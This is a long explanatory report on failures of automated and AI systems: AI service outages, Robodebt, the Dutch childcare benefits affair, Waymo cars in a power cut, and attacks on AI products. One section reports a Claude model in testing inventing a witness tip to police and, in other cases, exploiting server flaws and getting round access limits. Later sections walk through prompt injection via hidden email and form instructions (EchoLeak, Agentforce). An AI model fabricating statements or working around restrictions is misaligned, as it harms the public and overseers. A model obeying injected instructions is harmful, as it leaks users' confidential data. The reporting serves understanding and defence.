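CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* quotes the starting times for Claude and Grok from the companies' status pages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the causes, the end of Claude's outage and the times of the routing error. Grok was down for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OpenAI recorded more errors after its first fix. It closed the incident at 16:55, according to *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), Pulsetic's copy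 of OpenAI's status log.

All three services were therefore disrupted at the same time for between 34 and 93 minutes. The failures also affected the companies' coding tools and the APIs through which other firms' products use Claude and Grok. If the county benefit office's software had relied on one of those APIs, it could have stopped producing drafts even if nobody in the office had opened a chatbot.

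Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini. CircleID noted that day that Google had not acknowledged an incident, and the health record for Google's cloud services showed none.

### Shared computing, displaced users or coincidence

Claude and Grok probably failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI rents out computing capacity in Memphis, and it apologised that day to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. *Satellite Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists Anthropic as the user of one SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as users of another.

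A week later, 杨 gave a more specific account in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, reporting that construction work had accidentally disrupted a power line. SpaceX said the failure had taken some Grok models offline and affected customers including Anthropic and Google. People familiar with the company's first two data centres said the sites had opened with a fraction of the spare equipment that other large cloud companies install, so one broken part could stop a whole cluster of chips. SpaceX's new managers are adding backup power and cooling, which will slow construction.

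Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue and no outside supplier, so the evidence for a link is SpaceX's account and the timing. The two starting times are seven minutes apart, but status pages give approximate times, so the gap doesn't show which service failed first.

SpaceX rented the older Memphis data centre to Anthropic because slow connections and a mix of chip generations made it a poor fit for Grok, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. A customer who had bought Grok as a backup for Claude would have had little reason to suspect a link between the two.

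None of this explains the ChatGPT outage, which OpenAI blamed on a routing error, meaning its systems sent requests to the wrong place. Journalists who checked the status pages of Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and the network company Cloudflare that day found no major incidents reported, though CircleID points out that the services could share something those pages don't cover.

People who couldn't use Claude or Grok may have moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others, during the working morning on the American east coast. The same suspicion arose in June 2024, when Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed on the same morning as ChatGPT. A surge can also expose a routing error, for example if software responds by redistributing traffic, but a routing error can happen without a surge. Testing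 whether a surge caused ChatGPT's failure would require minute-by-minute traffic figures from all three companies.

The outages may have coincided by chance. *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026), by the status-page monitoring company IsDown, counted 14 official incidents at OpenAI that month, all minor. Pulsetic lists the September incident as minor too. If such incidents occur at random at January's rate, the chance that at least one begins during the 3 hours and 44 minutes when Claude or Grok was down is about 7 per cent. Such an overlap is unlikely on any given day, but AI companies have outages often enough to give it many chances to occur. ChatGPT and Claude had already failed on the same day in April, according to LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026).

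The evidence therefore best supports the view that a shared failure took down Claude and Grok that morning, and that OpenAI had a separate error, which users switching from those two services may have made worse.

### What the companies' logs count

Estimates of how often two AI services should be down at the same time depend heavily on what counts as an outage. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over 90 days ChatGPT was available 99.64 per cent of the time and Claude's website 99.4 per cent, which is about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude's website. If the two failed independently, they would be down together for less than three minutes in that period.

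The result is very different when calculated from the incident logs. IsDown counted about 45 hours of incidents at OpenAI in January and about 89 hours at Anthropic. If their timing were independent, incidents at the two companies would be expected to overlap for about five hours that month. An incident can stay open for hours while most requests succeed, and it may affect only one model or feature. But a customer that relies on that model or feature may still lose its whole service.

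IsDown found no official incidents in January at Google's Gemini, xAI (now SpaceXAI) or the Chinese company DeepSeek, though this may partly reflect what each company chooses to post. IsDown warns against comparing the providers directly because they differ so much in size.

OpenAI's longer write-ups are more useful for learning about causes. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 4 March 2026 an internal scheduling system carried out a large batch of queued actions at once, which cut the capacity available to several models for half an hour. It also reported that a change to traffic routing on 14 July crowded users onto too few machines for about 40 minutes, and that an incompatible update on 25 July disrupted the login service. All three were ordinary software faults that involved no change to the models.

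OpenAI traced a longer outage, of nearly seven hours on 23 July, to network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then disrupted it again.

### Counting complaints from users

The network-testing company Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, covering ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. Across the four AI services, days of marked disruption rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

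A day counts as a marked disruption if a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports over the 471 days. A service with a median of 20 reports, for example, needs more than 200. Using each service's own median keeps the most popular service from dominating the count merely because it has more users.

But the threshold doesn't rise as a service grows. Suppose a service normally gets five reports a day, then gains so many users that it normally gets 60. If the median for the whole period is still five, every ordinary day now counts as a marked disruption, even if the service is as reliable as before.

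Claude's figures are open to this problem. It had almost no reports for about the first 195 of the 471 days, until mid-July 2025. If those were its quietest days, its median for the whole period is lower than the count on about 85 per cent of later days. Claude's reports then exceeded ten times that median on 39 of 90 days in early 2026. Some of those days were surely real outages, since Anthropic logged 24 incidents in January alone, but an unknown share of the increase reflects growth. The other three services had 12 such days in the first quarter of 2026, compared with at most six a year earlier.

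ChatGPT shows the opposite effect, because its high median kept most of its bad days below the threshold. It still had four of the five largest days for complaints about AI services, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. Its median was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, which Ookla takes as a sign of better reliability.

The number of complaints also depends on how many people are paying attention, because news of an outage prompts them to check the service and report it. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 complaints in the United States on 3 September, although OpenAI had its first fix in place after 34 minutes and Grok was down for over three and a half hours. The count varies with where people complain, too. Pulsetic, which also collects user reports, received at most 11 an hour about the same incident. A benefit officer whose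 drafts stop appearing would probably call the software company rather than visit Downdetector, and might not know which AI model had failed.

### Two failures of ordinary software

Failures of conventional software have had much wider effects than any of these AI outages. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released the update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its security program, Falcon, runs deep inside the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike explained in its root-cause analysis that the update told the program to check 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the 21st, the program read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

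CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because earlier updates accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to check that position. The company had also sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

Less than 1 per cent of Windows computers crashed, but many belonged to large organisations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, hospitals postponed operations, and banks, broadcasters and some American emergency call centres lost access to systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand and one computer at a time. About 99 per cent of installations of the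 affected program were back online after ten days.

The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 began when an automated program deleted the list of network addresses for Amazon's DynamoDB database. Software uses these addresses to find the database, and several copies of the program keep the list current. According to Amazon's account, one copy, running unusually late, replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy was deleting old lists at that moment and deleted the one now in use. The database was still running, but software in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could no longer find it.

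Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. By then the fault had spread to other Amazon services that used the database, including the one that starts new virtual servers. That service no longer had an accurate record of which physical machines were available, and the backlog of work overwhelmed it when the database returned. Full recovery took until early afternoon in Seattle, about 14 hours after the outage began. Affected customers included Lloyds Bank, Britain's tax authority, Snapchat and Perplexity. Ookla cites the event as an example of a cloud failure that AI users notice quickly.

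CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their own computers, while Amazon's customers could do little but wait unless they already had a copy of their service running elsewhere. An organisation that rents an AI model over the internet is in the same position as Amazon's customers, so more technicians wouldn't speed up its recovery.

### Switching suppliers during an outage

On 3 September, the value of a second supplier depended on which one a customer had chosen. Claude had service problems for 173 minutes. A customer with Grok as a backup would have had about seven more minutes of service before Grok failed too. ChatGPT would have worked as a backup for the first 80 minutes. It was unreliable for at least 34 of the remaining 93 minutes, though not every user lost access.

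Some analysts concluded that companies with three model suppliers still depend on the same underlying equipment. Present evidence supports this for Claude and Grok but not for ChatGPT. Customers can still benefit from a second supplier if they can find out both who made its models and where it runs them.

The timings also assume that switching takes no time. The benefit office's software company would need an account with enough capacity at the second supplier, permission to send claimants' medical letters there, and instructions that work with the second model. It would have to test all this beforehand. If nobody had tried the second model on past appeals, there would be little evidence that it met Nevada's requirement that nine out of ten decisions be correct. A hurried switch during an outage could therefore cause a series of wrong decisions. For some tasks, staff who can still do the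 work by hand are a safer backup.

### What an outage costs the people who rely on it

Airlines count cancelled flights, so some of the damage from CrowdStrike's update was visible within days. Records of AI outages contain few comparable measures of damage. Status pages list affected products and error rates, and Downdetector counts complaints, but neither shows how many claims, diagnoses or loan decisions an outage delayed. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that the September failures, in which three suppliers went down together, highlighted businesses' growing reliance on AI (Kelly, 2026, *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*). He may well be right, but the failures alone don't show how much work stopped.

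The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) describes the harm on 3 September as users losing access to the services, and lists Gemini's outage among those that companies had confirmed. A second entry, OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), dates what appears to be the same event to June 2024 and mentions a possible link to Microsoft Azure. AI software wrote both summaries. Anyone using the monitor to count outages could count this event twice, once in the wrong year.

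Better figures would have to come from the organisations that use the models. A benefit office, for example, could record how many claims an outage delayed, how long the slowest took, how many its staff completed by hand and how many of those they got wrong. A two-hour outage might do no harm in an office that has a month to decide each claim, but a great deal in an emergency control room that has to choose where to send an ambulance.

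## Investigations of mistakes made by automated systems

Unlike an outage, a mistake can recur thousands of times before anyone with the power to stop it accepts that something is wrong. Investigators with access to internal records can find out which step was faulty, who knew about it and what happened to their warnings.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax office records and tried to recover overpayments going back to 2010.

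The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel people to give evidence, began work in August 2022 under the former judge Catherine Holmes. It received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Holmes's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Robodebt used fixed rules rather than a trained model, and the faulty step was income averaging. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered much longer periods, often a whole year. If those figures didn't match the earnings the person had reported, and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings.

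Here is an invented example. A benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A woman works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then loses her job and claims for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her yearly income of A$26,000, divided by 26, comes to A$1,000 a fortnight:

| | Her real earnings | Averaged earnings |
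|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while claiming | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,625 |

The system would demand A$5,525 from someone who owes nothing. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Someone who claimed all year, earned A$300 every second fortnight and reported none of it would have received A$975 too much. Their income averages A$150 a fortnight, so the system would find no debt.

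Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed government data for the Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The method was therefore least reliable for the kind of people who often need benefits.

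Before Robodebt, staff often asked an employer for payroll records when the figures didn't match. The scheme left recipients to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. It also removed the main limit on the number of cases. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as its staff had previously handled in a year.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the Robodebt plan might not be lawful. Whiteford raised the problem in 2017, though he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years.

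Tribunal members also ruled against averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case. The Commission found that officials had misled the national Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017. The Commission also severely criticised the Ombudsman's office, as barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes.

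A test case in the Federal Court ended the practice. In November 2019, while the case was pending, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone, and it then conceded the case. According to the court's later figures, the government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. It agreed to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

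Refunds could not repair all the harm. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. When he received the Commission's report, Prime Minister Albanese repeated its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The report made 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

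### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents a large part of their childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. For years it demanded the whole sum back if a parent had made even a small mistake. For example, if a parent received €12,000 towards a €14,000 bill but could prove paying only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000, the office could reclaim the full €12,000. It also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which stopped them from getting an ordinary repayment plan.

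A Dutch parliamentary committee examined the affair in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) and concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed officials and ministers, but also parliament for passing a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding the strictest reading of it. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government has since recognised more than 30,000 as victims.

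The affair involved both fixed rules and a trained model, and people who call it an "algorithm scandal" tend to conflate the two. The all-or-nothing repayment was a legal rule that people had chosen and applied. Officials also selected whole groups by hand. For example, they stopped payments to hundreds of families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used.

The trained model was used at an earlier stage. It had learned from past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors, and it gave each a risk score. Staff then examined the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax office had removed that input in 2018. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines*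 (2021), the staff who checked an application weren't told why the model had given it a high score.

The model's errors and the repayment rule made each other worse. The rule penalized small mistakes so heavily that being selected for a check could ruin a family. If the check had led only to a correction of €200, a wrong risk score would have done little harm. It isn't possible to say how many of the victims the model selected, since many came under suspicion in other ways.

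As in Australia, people inside and outside the government had seen the problem. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax office, advised in a memo that the office had wronged one group of families and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament didn't see it until 2020. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation in 2017, after investigating the treatment of 232 families. Parents who went to court usually lost, because judges accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

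A lawyer for some of the families, two journalists and a few members of parliament kept the matter from being dropped. The government resigned over it in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax office €2.75 million. A second parliamentary inquiry looked at Dutch fraud policy more widely and warned in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024) that something similar could happen again.

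### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had many cars on the road, and videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025).

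Waymo's cars combine trained models, which interpret sensor data, with rules that engineers have written. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The account doesn't describe any failure to recognise the dark signals.

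An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 remote workers answer requests from a fleet of driverless cars, and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening the fleet sends ten a minute and no car waits for a free worker. If a power failure raises that to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are standing still, and the last one will wait another five minutes. A company that assumes its cars will need help independently of one another will have far too few workers when one event makes them all need help at once.

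Waymo had added the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. They had worked in smaller power cuts, which probably made them look safer than they were. As this cut continued, the company paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in stages. It then began sending the fleet information about power cuts so that cars would hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also relies more on each car's software to make decisions when street conditions are most unusual.

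The figure of 7,000 crossings is hard to interpret because Waymo didn't publish how many cars got stuck or how long they waited. If only 1 per cent of crossings had ended in a long stop, about 70 junctions would have been blocked. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission, which both license driverless taxis, said they were looking into the incident. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should go further and require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could also damage the mobile networks the cars use to request help.

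Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish systems that people supervise and can interrupt from systems that need a person's approval to proceed. Waymo's cars are normally the first type, but a car becomes the second type whenever it requests confirmation, as many did at once during the power cut. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend requiring approval for high-consequence decisions, but warn that stress and too much information worsen people's judgement in a crisis. A plan that falls back on human approval therefore needs enough people to handle the requests on the worst day.

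### A false murder tip from an AI agent

On 18 July 2026, an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the agent, its foundation model Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police form for information from the public. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

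During a test, an Anthropic AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited it from submitting forms, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A person given the same instructions would have understood that they shouldn't invent a witness statement. The people who wrote the list had to foresee each kind of harmful act, and one gap in it applied to every page the test reached.

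The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic described that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data meant for paying or authorised users, or got round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. In most cases, the model couldn't complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

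The false tip did no known damage. The police website had marked it as spam, for reasons that officials didn't explain, and no detective received it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. A duty to report incidents would have shortened only those last nine days, unless it also required companies to look for incidents.

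Anthropic told the White House and each agency involved, and said it was changing how it trains its models. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also switched off live web access for all its internal evaluations. It will restore access only once it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Anthropic's account is weaker evidence than the findings of a public inquiry, because the company investigated its own product, chose which details to publish and didn't name the organisations affected, partly at their request. Its judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" covers only the cases it had found by then. The Philadelphia case is the best supported, because the police found the tip in their own records. It matters beyond one test because Anthropic sells the same models to many customers,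 whose instructions may have similar gaps.

### Why some mistakes lasted for years

The four cases differ greatly in how long they lasted and in who had to show that something was wrong:

| Case | Type of system | Time until correction | Staff who could have corrected it | Who had to show the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rules | More than four years | Mostly taken out of the process | The person billed |
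| Dutch childcare benefits | Fixed rules and a trained model | Many years | Present, but bound by a harsh rule | The parent |
| Waymo | Trained models and written rules | Hours | Present, but too few | Nobody, as the cars were in plain view |
| Claude's false tip | Foundation model | 72 days until discovery | Unaware of the tip | The company, by searching its records |

The technical faults were all simple. The two that did the most harm were a division by 26 and a rule that treated a small error like a large one. A policy limited to trained models would not have covered Robodebt, which is a good reason for the broad definition in Canada's rules.

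The two benefit systems probably kept going mainly because recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 people false bills, and only 100 of them have the documents and the energy to object. The other 900 pay or say nothing. A manager who counts objections would think the system is right nine times out of ten, even though all the bills are false. If the agency had to prove each debt before collecting it, it would find the fault in its own files within weeks.

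Keeping staff in the process isn't enough. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications needed to know why each one had received its score, and they needed permission to waive small errors. Waymo's remote workers could approve a crossing, but there weren't enough of them. The county benefit office, whose officers sign every draft, could have either problem.

In three of these cases, the mistake reached many people because a single organisation dealt with all of them. These cases are therefore good evidence of how one fault can spread through a large system, but they do not show how often faults spread between organisations that share a supplier. Deloitte's Medicaid systems come closer to showing spread between organisations, because KFF Health News reported similar problems in Michigan, Tennessee and Texas. However, it is unclear whether the states share any faulty code.

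The choice of cases also limits what these investigations can show about causes, because governments hold inquiries into disasters, not into benefit systems that have paid people correctly for ten years. Suppose investigators look at ten failures and find that nine of the agencies had cut the staff who used to check decisions. Those cuts would not distinguish the failed agencies from the rest if 90 per cent of all agencies with automated systems had made them too. The hiring and sepsis studies avoided this problem by counting every application or hospital stay in their records, including those where nothing went wrong.

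Ignored warnings are hard to interpret in hindsight. An inquiry that searches 958,000 documents after a disaster will find memos that predicted it, but the archives of successful projects probably contain memos that predicted failure too. The warnings about Robodebt deserve more weight than most because they identified the precise fault and tribunals repeatedly confirmed it. Inquiries also rarely measure how many mistakes staff made before automation. Without that figure, they can establish that a system harmed people unlawfully, but not whether a well-designed automated system would do better or worse than the staff it replaced.

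## Reports of attacks on AI systems in use

Nobody intended Robodebt or Waymo's cars to fail, but some people do try to make AI systems fail. News reports use the phrase "AI attack" both for attacks on AI systems, such as hiding an instruction in a doctor's letter, and for attacks that use an AI model to break into a computer, which may not run any AI.

Attacks that use AI as a tool still matter to the county benefit office, because its model runs on ordinary servers protected by ordinary passwords, and AI tools make these easier to break into. An intruder could read the claims, rewrite the model's standing instructions or switch the service off without knowing how the model works.

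Lower attack costs also weaken the protection that offices get from using different software. In the earlier example of 100 offices that all use different software, no attack was profitable, because each cost $50,000 to develop and stole only $1,000. If AI tools cut the development cost to $500, a criminal would make a $500 profit from each office. Shared software would still be the better target, since a single attack on 100 offices using the same software would make a $99,500 profit.

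### The British assessment of November 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers use software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences, and run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the software tries, in quick succession, everything a target has connected to the internet. Some victims had outages, and others lost control of their systems.

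The officials found only known faults, which organisations should already have fixed. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But organisations now have less time to fix such faults before someone finds them. A forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

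Martin also reports that these tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect. The NCSC is therefore more likely to hear about noisy attacks than quiet ones, so the assessment's "nearly everything" may not hold for attacks that nobody noticed. The advice also helps most when the victim controls the weak point. The county office, for example, can update its own computers but not its supplier's.

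Such evidence arrives slowly. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had launched its annual review with a warning of a coming "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being discovered. The later assessment dates the rise to September. Victims may take weeks to discover and report an attack, so if the latest month's figures show no rise, that is only weak evidence that none has begun.

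An analyst at CrowdStrike described an attacker who told an AI agent to find a way into a health care organisation in Argentina, with almost no further guidance. The agent found and used a well-known type of flaw within 90 minutes. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, describes an intruder who ran about a dozen AI agents inside a Sophos customer's network in May. The agents wrote malicious programs and tested them against three security products, including CrowdStrike's. The intruder later stole data and deployed ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Any technique that gets past a widely used security product may work against many of its customers.

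Two days after the NCSC's assessment, an attack hit DWP, the British department that runs the letter scanner and the call-routing system. DWP took its online benefit and pension services down as a precaution, and they were still down on 1 December, though it kept making payments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this. Speed is some evidence of AI, but ordinary automated tools are also fast. DWP described the attack only as an attempt to gain unauthorised access, according to *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline* (CBS News, 2026). This doesn't show whether the intruders reached the AI systems.

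### Hidden instructions in business assistants

The best-known flaw of this kind in a business product was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim found it and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential files, follow the instructions and send some of the files' contents to the outsider. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

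This was prompt injection, and Aim's email got past the filter Microsoft had built to catch such attacks. The shared component was Copilot, which ran on Microsoft's servers for every customer. Nobody has published the number of organisations exposed, but Microsoft had said in late 2024 that nearly 70 per cent of America's 500 largest companies used the product. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. By the time it published its findings in June, Microsoft had fixed the flaw for all customers without their having to install anything.

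Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. No one has produced contrary evidence, though outsiders can't search Microsoft's servers for signs of an earlier attack. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a single email could have worked against many companies, but not that anyone lost data.

Later in 2025, researchers at Noma Security found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents that deal with customers. The hidden instructions arrived through a public form on a company's website. Salesforce kept a list of web addresses it considered safe for the software to connect to, but the registration of one had lapsed. Noma bought that address for $5 and could then receive the data there. Salesforce tightened its controls six weeks after Noma's report, and no theft by this route is known.

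Both companies blocked a particular way of extracting data, but neither could make its model reliably ignore instructions in the material it reads. Dziemian and colleagues found this underlying weakness in every model they tested. Someone may therefore find another way to extract data, and customers would again depend on the supplier to block it.

### Stolen keys from the Drift chat tool

In August 2025, criminals stole data from companies that used Drift, an AI tool that chats with potential buyers on company websites. Drift needed access to each company's customer records, which many companies kept with Salesforce. It got this access through tokens, which are digital keys that let one program into another without a password. The criminals stole the tokens and used them to copy records, without needing to fool the chatbot.

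According to an investigation by Google's security subsidiary Mandiant, the intruders had access to the code repository of Drift's owner, Salesloft, at times between March and June. They then broke into Drift's cloud account, where they found the tokens. Google's researchers reported that the intruders copied data from Salesforce between 8 August and at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, which stopped further access within a day. By then, 12 days had passed since the copying began and about five months since the first break-in.

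Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. Several were security companies, including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. It is unclear how many suffered real harm, because a stolen list of business contacts matters much less than a stolen password. Cloudflare searched its stolen records, which included customers' requests for technical help, and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

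The experience of Okta, which sells login services, supports the NCSC's view of good practice. Okta said that someone had tried to use a stolen token to reach its Salesforce records. The attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. A customer that had set this restriction beforehand could limit the damage from a supplier's mistake.

The criminals also searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, a task that AI agents can do quickly. In the summer of 2026, models from four leading AI companies reached real systems during security tests, and most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, as Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An AI product that holds keys to its customers' other systems therefore gives attackers another way into those systems, however well its model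 resists hidden instructions.

### Two tampered versions of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets programmers call models from many suppliers in the same way. Companies use it partly because it makes switching models easy, which is useful during an outage. With LiteLLM, their requests to every model also pass through the same code.

On 24 March 2026, criminals published two tampered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers download packages. These versions searched computers for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the criminals. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the break-in to the security scanner Trivy, which they ran on their own code and which the same criminals had tampered with earlier that month.

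A programmer at the company FutureSearch noticed the attack because a bug in the malicious code crashed his computer. PyPI's administrators blocked the tampered versions within hours. Programmers were downloading LiteLLM millions of times a day, but only those who installed one of the two versions in those hours were at risk. Users of the maintainers' ready-made server package were not affected, because it specified an older version instead of fetching the newest.

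Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed a security incident and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Nobody has published a reliable count, and a victim has some reason to present itself as one of many, since that makes its own security look less unusual. Blocking the package stopped new infections but did nothing about the passwords the criminals already had, so each victim had to find out which of its passwords had been stolen and change them.

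The LiteLLM case is the clearest of these examples of a common-cause failure in AI software. A firm that bought models from three unrelated suppliers could still have lost the keys to all of them through the package that connected them. The attack was not data poisoning, because the criminals changed the code around the models and not the models' weights.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

By mid-November 2026, companies and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has made flaws easier to find. The firm estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of them, a similar share to before.

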